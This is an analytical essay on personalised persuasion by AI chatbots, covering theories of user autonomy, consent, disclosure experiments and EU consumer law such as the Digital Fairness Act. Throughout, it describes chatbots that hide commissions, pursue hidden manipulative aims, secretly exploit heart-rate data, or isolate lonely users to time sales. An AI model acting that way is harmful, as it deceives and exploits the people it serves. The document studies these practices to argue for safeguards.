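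Drawing on relational views, Xu and colleagues say that leaving a user alone is not enough, because she also needs the capacity to decide, adequate information and freedom from pressure. Helberger and colleagues add that she needs options that are really open to her and easy to see. A platform can steer her away from alternatives without removing them or impairing her ability to reason. Having such options also matters for consent, since a person may agree to an influence only because she sees no alternative.

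Relational autonomy supports safeguards that preserve users' access to other people and other options. A careers chatbot might have to include courses that pay it no commission and tell users how to contact a human adviser. A companion app might have to stop claiming that nobody else understands the user. Governments could also fund a public careers service, which might help the second nurse more than any rule about chatbots.

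The claim that people learn to think for themselves with other people's help insults nobody. Stronger versions of this claim are riskier because, under them, a person can approve of her life after careful reflection and still not count as autonomous. An official could then use her circumstances as a reason to override her. John Christman has objected that such versions build an ideal of how people should relate to one another into the definition of autonomy.

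The man who prefers his app to other people's company would be an obvious target for this kind of interference. Yet an app may give some isolated people the support that matters on relational views. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion systems eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. Taking away such support without offering anything better would be a mistake.

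Relational autonomy is more useful for explaining who is easy to manipulate than for defining manipulation. A persuader can deceive someone with many friends or give honest advice to someone with none. The relational view also explains why some influences are especially harmful. When the companion app reminds the man that none of his friends has written today, it may weaken the relationships that could help him judge what the app tells him.

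### The interpreting but constrained audience

Stuart Hall, a founder of British cultural studies, set out a fourth picture in *Encoding and Decoding in the television discourse* (1973). Broadcasters have to turn an event into a story before they can transmit it, and viewers then have to make sense of the story. Hall called these steps encoding and decoding, and argued that the first does not determine the second.

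In a later version, *Encoding/Decoding* (1980), Hall distinguishes three ways viewers might respond to arguments for limiting wages. One viewer accepts that limits are in the national interest. Another agrees in general but is still willing to strike for better pay. A third hears "class interest" whenever someone mentions the national interest. All three may have fully understood the argument. Hall presented these as hypothetical positions that researchers still had to test, as Morley did in his work on *Nationwide*.

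Hall thought broadcasters set some of the limits within which viewers interpret a programme, so viewers can't give it whatever meaning they like. He criticised researchers who explained differences between viewers by "selective perception", because interpretations form clusters and are less individual than the phrase suggests. He thought social and economic relations also shape people's gratifications. In his account, viewers are active, but the needs and ideas they start from are not entirely their own.

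The nurse can respond to the chatbot in similar ways. She might accept its advice, agree that job security matters but decide to stay in nursing, or conclude that this is what a company would say. But interpreting the advice won't tell her about a course that the chatbot left out. A television debate would also have continued unchanged whatever her response, while the chatbot can use her response to choose its next argument. This is an example of what Mathieu and Pruulmann Vengerfeldt call a data loop in *The data loop of media and audience*.

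Livingstone (2018), in *Audiences in an age of datafication*, warns against assuming that audiences are gullible, and her warning applies to anyone who proposes safeguards. Twentieth-century theorists of media power kept making this assumption, although studies of real audiences contradicted it. She argues that fears about gullible audiences now get in the way of research on social media platforms and their use of data, and that they obscure people's connection to public life, including their capacity to act as citizens and press for regulation.

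*Two concepts from television audience research in times of datafication and disinformation* (Ong and Das, 2019) quotes a further claim by Livingstone, that the fiction of a docile audience implies another fiction, an all-powerful media industry that "will never succumb to the rule of law". Both fictions may serve the media's interests. An advertising company, for example, benefits when its clients believe that users are easy to persuade and when lawmakers believe that regulating it is hopeless.

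This is a strong objection to basing safeguards on gullibility, but not to safeguards themselves. It suggests involving users in them. Researchers learned what ChatGPT stores about people partly because users donated their data. Lawmakers could make such work easier by letting researchers and user groups compare what a system tells different people. For example, nurses might find that the chatbot recommends the same course to all of them. Lawmakers could also give users a say in writing the rules.

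However, companies can use the idea that audiences interpret messages for themselves as an excuse. Ong and Das cite James Curran's 1990 complaint that scholars who celebrated individual interpretation had strengthened the case for deregulation and against public service broadcasting in Europe. They also quote Roger Silverstone, who argued that active audiences must take responsibility for their actions. This is fair when someone spreads a cruel rumour, but a company could use the same argument to blame the nurse for trusting its advice. Ong and Das want to recognise that people interpret messages differently without treating this as a reason to leave platforms' power unchallenged.

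This view is the least condescending of the four, because it assumes that people understand much of what they see and can argue with it. But it is little help in identifying manipulation. Every news bulletin favours some interpretations over others, and Hall thought that broadcasters often reproduced the views of the powerful without meaning to. Hiding a commission is a different kind of wrong, and lawmakers would need something besides Hall's theory to explain the difference.

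### Choosing an assumption for each rule

The four pictures of users can all be true of the same person, so lawmakers do not have to choose one for every purpose. They can justify a ban on invented shortages by assuming only that busy people rely on shortcuts. A rule about psychological profiles also depends on the assumption that a seller can learn where each customer is weak. Lawmakers should assume no more about users than a rule requires, because each further assumption gives opponents something to dispute and may offend the people the rule protects.

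| Assumption about users | What it implies for autonomy | Safeguard it best supports | Main cost | Is it condescending? | Does it identify manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, rational and autonomous | People's choices express their own judgement | Bans on lies and threats | Overlooks influence that people cannot see | No | Poorly, since a manipulated choice can look like any other |
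| Bounded rationality | People have their own aims but may mistake the means | Cooling-off periods, bans on invented shortages | Officials may treat tastes as errors | It can be | Only with a further test, such as whether a cue is false |
| Situational vulnerability | Self-government varies with circumstances and sellers' power | Limits on using personal profiles to exploit people | May obscure who needs help most | Mostly not | Partly, by considering what people would condone and can prevent |
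| Relational autonomy | Self-government depends on relationships and real options | Access to alternatives and human advice | Strong versions can override considered choices | Strong versions can be | No, but it helps to explain who is at risk |
| Interpreting but constrained | People judge messages within limits that others set | Outside scrutiny, a say for users in the rules | Companies can use it to blame users | No | No |

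## What can consent to personalised persuasion settle?

Suppose that when the man first opened the companion app, a screen told him that the app would adapt to his mood and might recommend products, and he tapped "I agree". If he later complains about the midnight offer, the company can answer that he consented to it. This would be a good answer if it were true, because consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. In *Murky Consent*, Daniel Solove (2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase for this, "moral magic", and her example that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party. Whether the man's tap makes the midnight offer permissible depends on what counts as consent and on what he agreed to.

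### Five conditions

The best-developed account of consent comes from medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) start from five elements that most writers accept: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and consent. They think the consent element should be authorisation, meaning that the person gives permission rather than merely going along.

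A thorough *disclosure* would cover what the software infers about the man, what it does with the inference and who profits. The screen mentioned moods and products but not the connection between them. Faden and Beauchamp point out that disclosure matters only as a way to help people understand, since a doctor can consent to a familiar procedure even if nobody explains it to her. An engineer who built the app's sales system could likewise consent without an explanation, but most users know only what the company tells them.

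*Understanding* is harder to achieve. Solove cites an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and colleagues in which simpler privacy notices had essentially no effect on comprehension. He also cites a survey in which 52 per cent of people wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential. The man could misread "adapts to your mood" as a promise that the app will be kind when he is sad.

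His agreement is *voluntary* if nobody else controls it. On his first evening he could have refused and tried another app. If the company asks him a year later, and refusing would mean losing a companion that remembers his whole year, he is under much more pressure to agree.

*Competence* means the ability to perform a particular task, and Faden and Beauchamp stress that it varies with the task and the time. Someone with bipolar disorder may be unable to decide about treatment during a manic episode but able to a month later. Ordinary loneliness one evening does not make an adult incompetent to decide to spend $15. If the man's consent fails, it is probably because one of the other conditions isn't met.

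The last condition is *authorisation*. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who simply follows the doctor's orders to a child who submits to a school principal's spanking without giving permission for it. Someone who authorises a procedure gives another person the authority to carry it out and accepts some responsibility for the result. A person who taps "I agree" to dismiss a screen has probably done neither.

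Faden and Beauchamp also separate this kind of consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her twin sister after careful thought, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they describe, a signed form could count as valid consent even if the patient had not understood it, provided a reasonable person would have. The company's record of the man's tap may be like that signature. Faden and Beauchamp argue that we should judge institutional rules by how well they pick out real authorisations.

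They use the term "informed consent" only for medicine and research, so applying it to chatbots extends their account. The extension makes most sense where the influence is serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, intervening in someone's body or private sphere without adequate consent is impermissible, at least when the intervention is substantial. A chatbot probably doesn't need a formal consent procedure to remember that a user is vegetarian.

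### Consent to what?

The nurse could give her careers chatbot at least three permissions: to store her conversations, to adapt its replies to what it has stored, and to try to persuade her to take a particular course. Granting one does not grant the next, just as a patient who lets a hospital keep her records has not agreed to let it use them to sell her insurance.

She could also give the last permission without the others. Someone preparing for a debate might ask a chatbot with no memory to argue him out of his position as forcefully as it can. He has consented to persuasion and its purpose, but not to any collection of data beyond the conversation.

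Companies and campaigns have reason to blur the difference between permission to inform and permission to persuade, because people object more to persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a planned campaign contact. People in both countries found the contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy when the campaign wanted to persuade them than when it only offered information. They also judged contact by a chatbot more harshly than contact by a human. Participants were reacting to a description, on political issues they cared about, and a shopper might mind less. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that someone who asks for information has agreed to persuasion.

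### Inferences that nobody can list in advance

Even a company that wanted to tell the man everything could not on the first evening, because it does not yet know what its software will infer. Solove quotes Dennis Hirsch's point that people "cannot understand what information they are really disclosing" when companies draw non-obvious conclusions from data. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years, says he still does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

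Chatbots might even draw such inferences from bodily signals. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. In the comparison conversations the chatbot had neither the data nor the instructions, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. But participants who had agreed to wear the headset could hardly have guessed that the chatbot would use their pupil size to decide how to argue with them.

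Patients consent to operations even though surgeons cannot predict everything, and Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding for consent, not complete understanding. This is a fair reply to the claim that consent to personalisation is impossible. But unlike a surgeon, who does not choose the complications, the company decides how to use an inference after making it. Once its software has concluded that the man is lonely and likely to buy, the company could tell him so and ask whether it may use this to time offers, so that he knows which inference he is being asked about.

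Asking every time also has a drawback. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, calls the present system "privacy self-management" because it leaves each person to weigh the harms and benefits of every use of their data. He argues that this does not scale, since thousands of organisations ask and people stop considering each request. He also argues that the harms are better assessed together than one decision at a time. The nurse might reasonably let a chatbot remember her savings, her shifts and her fear of failure if asked about each separately, and still object to the profile they form together.

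### When the persuader asks for consent

The companion app might ask for consent itself, in the voice the man has grown fond of: "I'd love to understand you better. May I?" The company could test many versions of the request and show each user the one most likely to win their agreement. It would then be using personalised persuasion, without the man's consent, to get him to consent to it.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which discusses social robots, argues that a choice "cannot be consent" if the user thinks it is her own when someone else prompted it, however well informed she is. This seems too strong, because almost every request influences the person who receives it. A charity that asks politely gets more donations than one that asks rudely, and its donors still consent.

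The company can also largely avoid the problem. It could make the request outside the conversation, in fixed wording that it has not optimised for agreement, and make refusing as easy as accepting. Someone outside the company could write the request. This wouldn't help the man foresee future inferences, but it would keep the app's affectionate language from influencing his decision.

### Later approval

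If consent in advance is so difficult, perhaps it is enough that people approve afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives the most useful evidence on this. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive afterwards from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when a chatbot was told to promote them.

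Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After that, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book did so again.

The readers' approval may have been sound. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who has found a good novel has little reason to return it just because somebody promoted it. But the chatbot had also shaped what the readers knew. It had argued for the sponsored book and not for its rivals, and the readers still hadn't heard the case for the rivals when they learned of the sponsorship. The nurse, likewise, might learn of the commission and still prefer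 the course because she never heard about a better one.

Later approval is therefore better evidence when the person has had time to think, knows how the influence worked and has consulted a source the persuader did not choose. Even then, it cannot show that she consented beforehand. If someone borrows a neighbour's car without asking, the neighbour may not mind, but the borrower still needed permission.

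### What labels and warnings change

Disclosure is the part of consent that researchers have tested most, and its effects depend heavily on what people are told. Telling them that a text comes from an AI does little to change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as paying student athletes. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The shift was almost the same whether or not readers saw an AI label, although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw one believed it. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI.

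Labelling a chatbot as AI may add nothing to what users already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Opinion moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose.

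A warning can reduce persuasion even if it does not reveal which way the chatbot will argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers can prompt chatbots to persuade people and that chatbots may present information selectively. This cut the change in political attitudes by about 48 per cent. Some participants were also told which way their chatbot would argue, but this made no significant further difference.

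*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure during the conversation. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone with money questions towards risky decisions. Without disclosure, participants moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. The shift was 3.3 points among those who saw a notice after the third reply, with tags on manipulative replies and explanations of the tactics and hidden incentives.

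Salvi and colleagues found that disclosure protected people much less when they were shopping. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 per cent who did so without a warning. This may differ from the political studies because the shoppers had less to lose. Someone who learns that a chatbot has been instructed to change her vote has a reason to resist it, while someone who wants a good thriller may not care who paid for the recommendation. The nurse has more at stake than someone choosing a book, so the shopping result is weak evidence that disclosure would fail her.

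These results suggest that much of a chatbot's influence depends on people not having its purpose in mind. They do not show that warnings make people more discerning, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to future work. Their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall, which is mildly reassuring.

Accurate disclosure also requires knowing the chatbot's actual tactics and aims. Smith and colleagues' tags were accurate because their software could read the chatbot's plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from 100 replies alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Users have no better chance of identifying the tactics by themselves. Because an operator could misreport its aims, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

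None of these experiments tested authorisation. Participants learned something about the chatbot and then talked to it, but nobody offered them a neutral version or asked whether they wanted to be persuaded.

### What follows on each view of the user

If users are rational and autonomous, clear consent settles a great deal. Suppose the company separately asks the man if it can time offers for evenings when he seems lonely, and he agrees after thinking about it. On this view, the company may go ahead. His buying more as a result would be no more of a problem than a man exercising more because he hired a strict trainer.

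If the user's rationality is bounded, or his situation makes him easy to exploit, the same consent needs support. The feature could stay off unless he turns it on, the company could make him wait before it takes effect, and the law could limit what he can spend. Delay has a drawback, which Faden and Beauchamp's test for consent rules helps us see. Other things being equal, they prefer a rule that yields more genuine consents, misses fewer of them and accepts fewer false ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people use the app and 500 of them genuinely want mood-based offers.

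| | One tap is enough | Users must confirm the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine consents that count | 500 | 450 |
| Genuine consents that the rule misses | 0 | 50 |
| False consents that count | 400 | 100 |

The test does not rank these rules, because the delay prevents 300 false consents but loses 50 real ones. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. The 50 people who forgot to confirm can do so another day, while the 300 would have received sales pitches at their lowest moments without really having agreed to them. Delay seems right here, though it would be excessive for a text-size setting. Solove similarly wants the consent process to become more demanding as the risk rises, with measures to slow people down when it is high.

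On a relational view, some duties should bind the company whatever the user signs. For example, a rule might forbid the app to discourage the man from ringing his sister. If users could waive this rule, the company would ask them all to do so, and those with nobody to advise them against it would probably be among the first to agree. The waiver would also let the app discourage the contact that might later help them reconsider.

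The law already prevents people from waiving some protections. Solove observes that shoppers may consent to unhealthy food but not to tainted food. The example also suggests a limit on such rules, because people may have reasons to eat unhealthy food, but hardly anyone has a reason to want tainted food. A duty not to isolate users, unlike a duty to make them see their friends, resembles the ban on tainted food.

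### Stronger forms of consent

Specific consent would require the company to ask separately about memory, adaptation and sales. Revocable consent would let the man change his mind, which Solove considers essential because it guarantees a way out even when the original agreement was dubious. For this to work, the change must apply to everything the system has learned. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT could still reveal some details after users had deleted them. In Yang's experiment, an assistant given a new instruction to cancel an arrangement followed its history with the user instead. Revoking consent also cannot undo a belief the man has already been persuaded to hold, such as that his friends have lost interest in him.

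A switch that can only turn off all personalisation may be too crude. Rahman and colleagues, whose participants noticed personalisation but still moved towards the AI's ranking, propose letting people inspect, remove or counter personalisation before a system uses personal information to argue for an outcome. The nurse could then ask for advice again with her money worries removed from the profile, and compare the two answers.

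An advance instruction lets the user set terms for later. One afternoon the man might tell the app never to offer him anything for sale after ten at night, even if he sounds interested. This uses Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between authorising someone broadly, within general guidelines, and authorising only one carefully limited act. The instruction lets him decide while he is calm, without having to predict what the software will infer.

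If he wants the offer at midnight and the app refuses, his afternoon wishes seem to override his current ones, but the instruction restricts only the app's selling. He can still open the subscription page himself, and he can change the instruction, perhaps with effect from the next morning. The app just can't talk him into changing it. An instruction that locked him out of buying altogether would need a stronger defence, although some gamblers want that.

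Solove's own proposal relies less on consent. He thinks governments should treat most agreements about personal data as "murky consent", which gives a company only a weak licence that courts or regulators can cancel. The company would have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, avoid unreasonable risks and observe a duty of loyalty by putting users' interests before its own. He compares this relationship to the one between a trustee or other fiduciary and the people who depend on them.

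A duty of loyalty suits personalised persuasion because it covers inferences nobody could have disclosed in advance. A careers chatbot bound by this duty could use the nurse's fear of failure to explain a course gently, but not to sell her the course that pays its operator most. The duty would protect her even if she never found out about the commission.

The main problem is deciding what her interests are. If the company decides, it may conclude that they coincide with its profits, but letting a regulator decide would be paternalistic. Solove leans towards the second option when he says that murky consent should be invalid if it is a bad deal for people. A narrower duty would judge the chatbot by the user's stated purpose. The nurse asked which course would suit her, so the chatbot would have to try to answer that question, even if an official thought she should stay in nursing. This duty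 would not protect someone whose purpose is itself a product of the influence, but it is much easier to reconcile with respect for people's choices.

Solove also wants companies to be unsure what murky consent permits, so that they use data cautiously. That uncertainty would also affect honest companies, and might deter some from offering services that their users understand and want.

### Does discounting consent discount the person?

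The obvious objection to treating an adult's consent as only partly valid is that it lets an official or a philosopher discount a choice the adult has already made. Nancy Kim, whom Solove quotes, warns against using people's cognitive and emotional limits to justify taking decisions away from them. Solove agrees that if the law overrode every flawed consent, people would rarely be free to decide anything. Some people do want to trade their data for a discount.

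The reply is that respecting a person's consent means caring whether she gave it. Suppose a patient signs a form believing that it covers one operation, and the surgeon performs another. The surgeon cannot defend himself by saying he respected her signature. Likewise, someone can say the nurse did not consent to the commission without thinking her foolish, because the company never asked her about it.

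This reply works only when something was wrong with the request or with what she knew. It gives no reason to overrule a smoker who asks for personalised persuasion to help him quit and understands how it works. Anyone who wants to forbid that arrangement has to say whom it harms or admit that they are protecting him from his own considered choice.

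## What kind of user do consumer and AI laws assume?

EU consumer law judges most selling practices by their likely effect on an imaginary average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Hinrichs and De Hert's *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025) traces this concept to a 1979 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to banning products. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law on how businesses may treat their customers, has used it since 2005. The average consumer resembles the active, rational user of gratifications research, but courts use the concept to set a standard for sellers, regardless of what real shoppers are like.

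### How the test works

Suppose the nurse lived in the EU and complained about the careers chatbot that hid its commission. A court would consider what a typical user of such a chatbot would know and notice, and whether the hidden commission was likely to make that user take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If so, the practice materially distorts the typical user's behaviour. The court would not need to find out how careful the nurse herself had been, and a seller who fools only very naive people does not break the rule.

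The nurse would have a good case. The Court of Justice has said that "reasonably well-informed" covers what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not facts specific to the transaction, which the seller may have a duty to provide. A careful person can know that companies want to make money without knowing that this chatbot earns a commission on this course. So the nurse does not have to show that users are gullible, and the company's failure to disclose the commission matters more if the average consumer weighs facts carefully.

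A separate rule lowers the standard for some groups. It applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the seller could reasonably have foreseen this. The court then judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. If an advertisement told children that their friends would laugh at them for not having a certain toy, the court would consider its effect on a typical child.

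The man who bought a subscription at midnight fits this rule badly, because loneliness isn't on the list. The directive's provisions on aggressive selling let a court consider whether a seller exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement, but one lonely evening may not be grave enough. A court would therefore probably ask how the average user would have responded to the offer.

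### Loans, insurance and cognitive bias

An Italian court challenged the concept of the average consumer in a case about the bank Compass Banca. When customers signed for a personal loan, the bank also presented them with an insurance policy covering risks unrelated to the loan. They were free to refuse the policy, but the Italian competition authority thought many believed the loan and the insurance came together. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the loan and signing the policy. The bank called this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority considered insufficient. In November 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice, pointing out that people who apply for loans typically need money quickly.

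The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Council asked whether the law should still treat the average consumer as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, or take account of bounded rationality and give consumers more protection.

In its judgment of 14 November 2024, the Court kept the definition but said that it does not describe a perfectly rational person. The average consumer is only *reasonably* observant, so cognitive biases may affect her. The Court cited earlier decisions in which it had accepted that people pay more attention to some goods than to others, and that a seller who provides all the required information can still mislead them by emphasising the wrong part. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Emiliou, had observed that nobody would need protection from distorted choices if consumers always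 acted rationally.

But the Court also held, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), that not every risk of a cognitive bias materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour. An authority has to establish that the practice would do so "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation".

Offering the loan and the insurance together was not automatically aggressive, because it did not in itself involve pressure, but it could be misleading if it made customers think they could not have one without the other. The Court left that decision to the Italian courts. It also held that an authority may order a cooling-off period once it has established that a trader acted unfairly, if nothing less restrictive would work equally well. The directive does not allow authorities to impose such a period on traders in general as a precaution. By the same reasoning, an authority could not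 use the directive to make every companion app delay late-night purchases until morning, but it might impose a delay on one company that had exploited its users.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a "very cautious adaptation". They welcome its explicit recognition of biases but think the threshold for acting on them is high, and they expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. They note that the Court did not take up the idea that vulnerability is universal. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, predicts that some readers will find nothing new in the judgment and others will celebrate it as a victory for behavioural economics. It warns against reducing the test to an empirical exercise. Under the directive, the test is not statistical, and judges have to use their own judgement about how consumers typically react. According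 to the commentary, this means in the end deciding how much protection consumers ought to have.

That seems right, and it limits what experiments can contribute. A judge could learn from Sabour's study that many people follow an adviser with a hidden goal into a bad choice. However many people do so, she would still have to decide whether a reasonably careful person may rely on such an adviser.

Personalisation creates a further problem for any test based on an average. Suppose a company has ten sales tactics, each of which works on a different tenth of its 1,000 customers, and it uses customer profiles to choose the right tactic for each person. A court that examines each tactic separately will find that 900 customers would resist it, so the average consumer seems safe even though all 1,000 buy. The court could instead treat the matching of tactics to customers as the practice it is judging,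 and consider how a typical customer would respond to the tactic chosen for her. The Court's reasoning doesn't seem to prevent this, but an authority would need access to the company's system to prove what the system did.

### The Digital Fairness Act keeps the average consumer

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Before it can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must negotiate it, and either may demand changes. According to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, the whole regulation is scheduled to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

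The Commission had considered going further, consulting on whether to change the legal definition of the consumer to reflect how people behave online, according to *Digital Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, replied that redefining the average consumer was one of several ideas that would "upend settled principles of EU law".

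The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the average-consumer benchmark. According to its explanatory memorandum, the proposal carries over the substance of the old directive, including the general clause on unfair practices, where the benchmark mainly applies. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, confirms that the text still distinguishes between average and vulnerable consumers. Some members of the European Parliament doubt that this distinction makes sense online. One of them, Christel Schaldemose, said that most people can be deceived on the internet and that everyone is at risk.

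The proposal does change who counts as vulnerable. The old list covers infirmity, age and credulity, while the new one replaces infirmity with disability and adds any personal misfortune or situation serious enough to cloud someone's judgement (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not just categories such as age.

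This moves the law only partway towards the idea of situational vulnerability. Someone whose husband died last month would probably qualify. The man with the companion app might not, because he could still judge whether he wanted a subscription, even though he was lonelier than usual. Under the theory, he is vulnerable because the company can detect his mood and act on it, whereas under the proposed wording, his vulnerability depends on how badly his circumstances have impaired his judgement.

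Critics object to the new wording for opposite reasons. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the online civil rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), complains that under the proposal "being vulnerable is no longer enough", although exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. The technology trade association CCIA Europe thinks the wording covers too much. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), it worries that companies will have to monitor their users to find out who is in financial distress or has an addiction.

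The worry about monitoring is reasonable, because a company cannot allow for a circumstance it doesn't know about. The Commission has partly dealt with this in the articles on personalised advertising and prices, which state that traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. The general vulnerability test is less clear, because it covers what a trader could reasonably foresee. But a company that already infers loneliness to time its offers has little basis for objecting that the law would make it look for loneliness.

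### Manipulative interfaces, profiles and AI agents

Most of the new rules cover particular practices. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. It would apply to any trader with a website or app, whereas a similar ban in the EU's existing Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. An annex lists practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports ten, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

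An authority would not have to show how the average consumer reacts to a practice on the list. If the careers chatbot told the nurse that two places were left when there were forty, the false number would be enough to make the practice unfair. Breaches of the other new digital rules would also count as unfair in themselves.

The rules on personalisation are narrower. Traders could not use profiles to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or base the targeting on specially protected data such as health records. They also could not use profiles to set prices in ways likely to harm people they know to be minors or vulnerable. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits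 it. That ban would have applied to the midnight offer more directly than anything in the article does. The company might still break the rule on specially protected data if its software had inferred a health condition such as depression, but an inference that someone is lonely is less clearly health data. Someone could also argue that the affectionate message was part of a manipulative interface under Article 10, but a court would then have to decide what "manipulate" means, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

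The proposal also covers AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, considers these rules especially important and says they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. The average-consumer test is hard to apply to agents. If the nurse tells an agent to find and book a course, no consumer reads the offers, and a seller might gain more by influencing the software than by influencing her. Asking her to confirm the booking would prevent unwanted purchases, but it would not tell her why the agent rejected the other courses.

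### An off switch for addictive features

The sharpest dispute is about Article 17, which deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

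Another clarification in the proposal would bring this subject under consumer law. Sibony and colleagues explain that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision", which the law protects from distortion. When the companion chatbot that De Freitas studied kept people talking after they said goodbye, they paid nothing, but under this definition they still made a decision that a company may not unfairly distort.

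The KIDS Act would ban such features for children, while the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to let adults turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks this leaves users to protect themselves against practices that companies "deliberately design, test and profit from". She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and then blamed the law for the annoyance. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens in the European Parliament, made the same comparison and added that technology companies had wanted this arrangement.

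The Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because the change might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave a reason closer to the respect argument. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many adults like some of these features, such as a record of how many days in a row they have exercised or practised a language. The Commission wants to let them choose, and the switch would have to be "very visible".

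Virkkunen's reason justifies a law that lets adults have the features, but they could have them under either default. Someone who likes her exercise record can turn it on as easily as someone else can turn off endless scrolling. The default matters for people who never open the settings, and the research on habit suggests there are many of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people use an app and one in five of those who dislike a setting changes it.

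| On reflection, how many want the feature? | Feature on unless turned off | Feature off unless turned on |
|---|---|---|
| 400 want it, 600 do not | 480 are stuck with it | 320 go without it |
| 600 want it, 400 do not | 320 are stuck with it | 480 go without it |

Neither default gives everyone what they want, so the Commission's choice would be right for a feature that most users value on reflection. It may well be right for exercise records and wrong for autoplay, and lawmakers could set different defaults for the two. The harms also differ, because someone who goes without an exercise record loses a small pleasure, while someone stuck with a feature that encourages compulsive use may lose hours every week.

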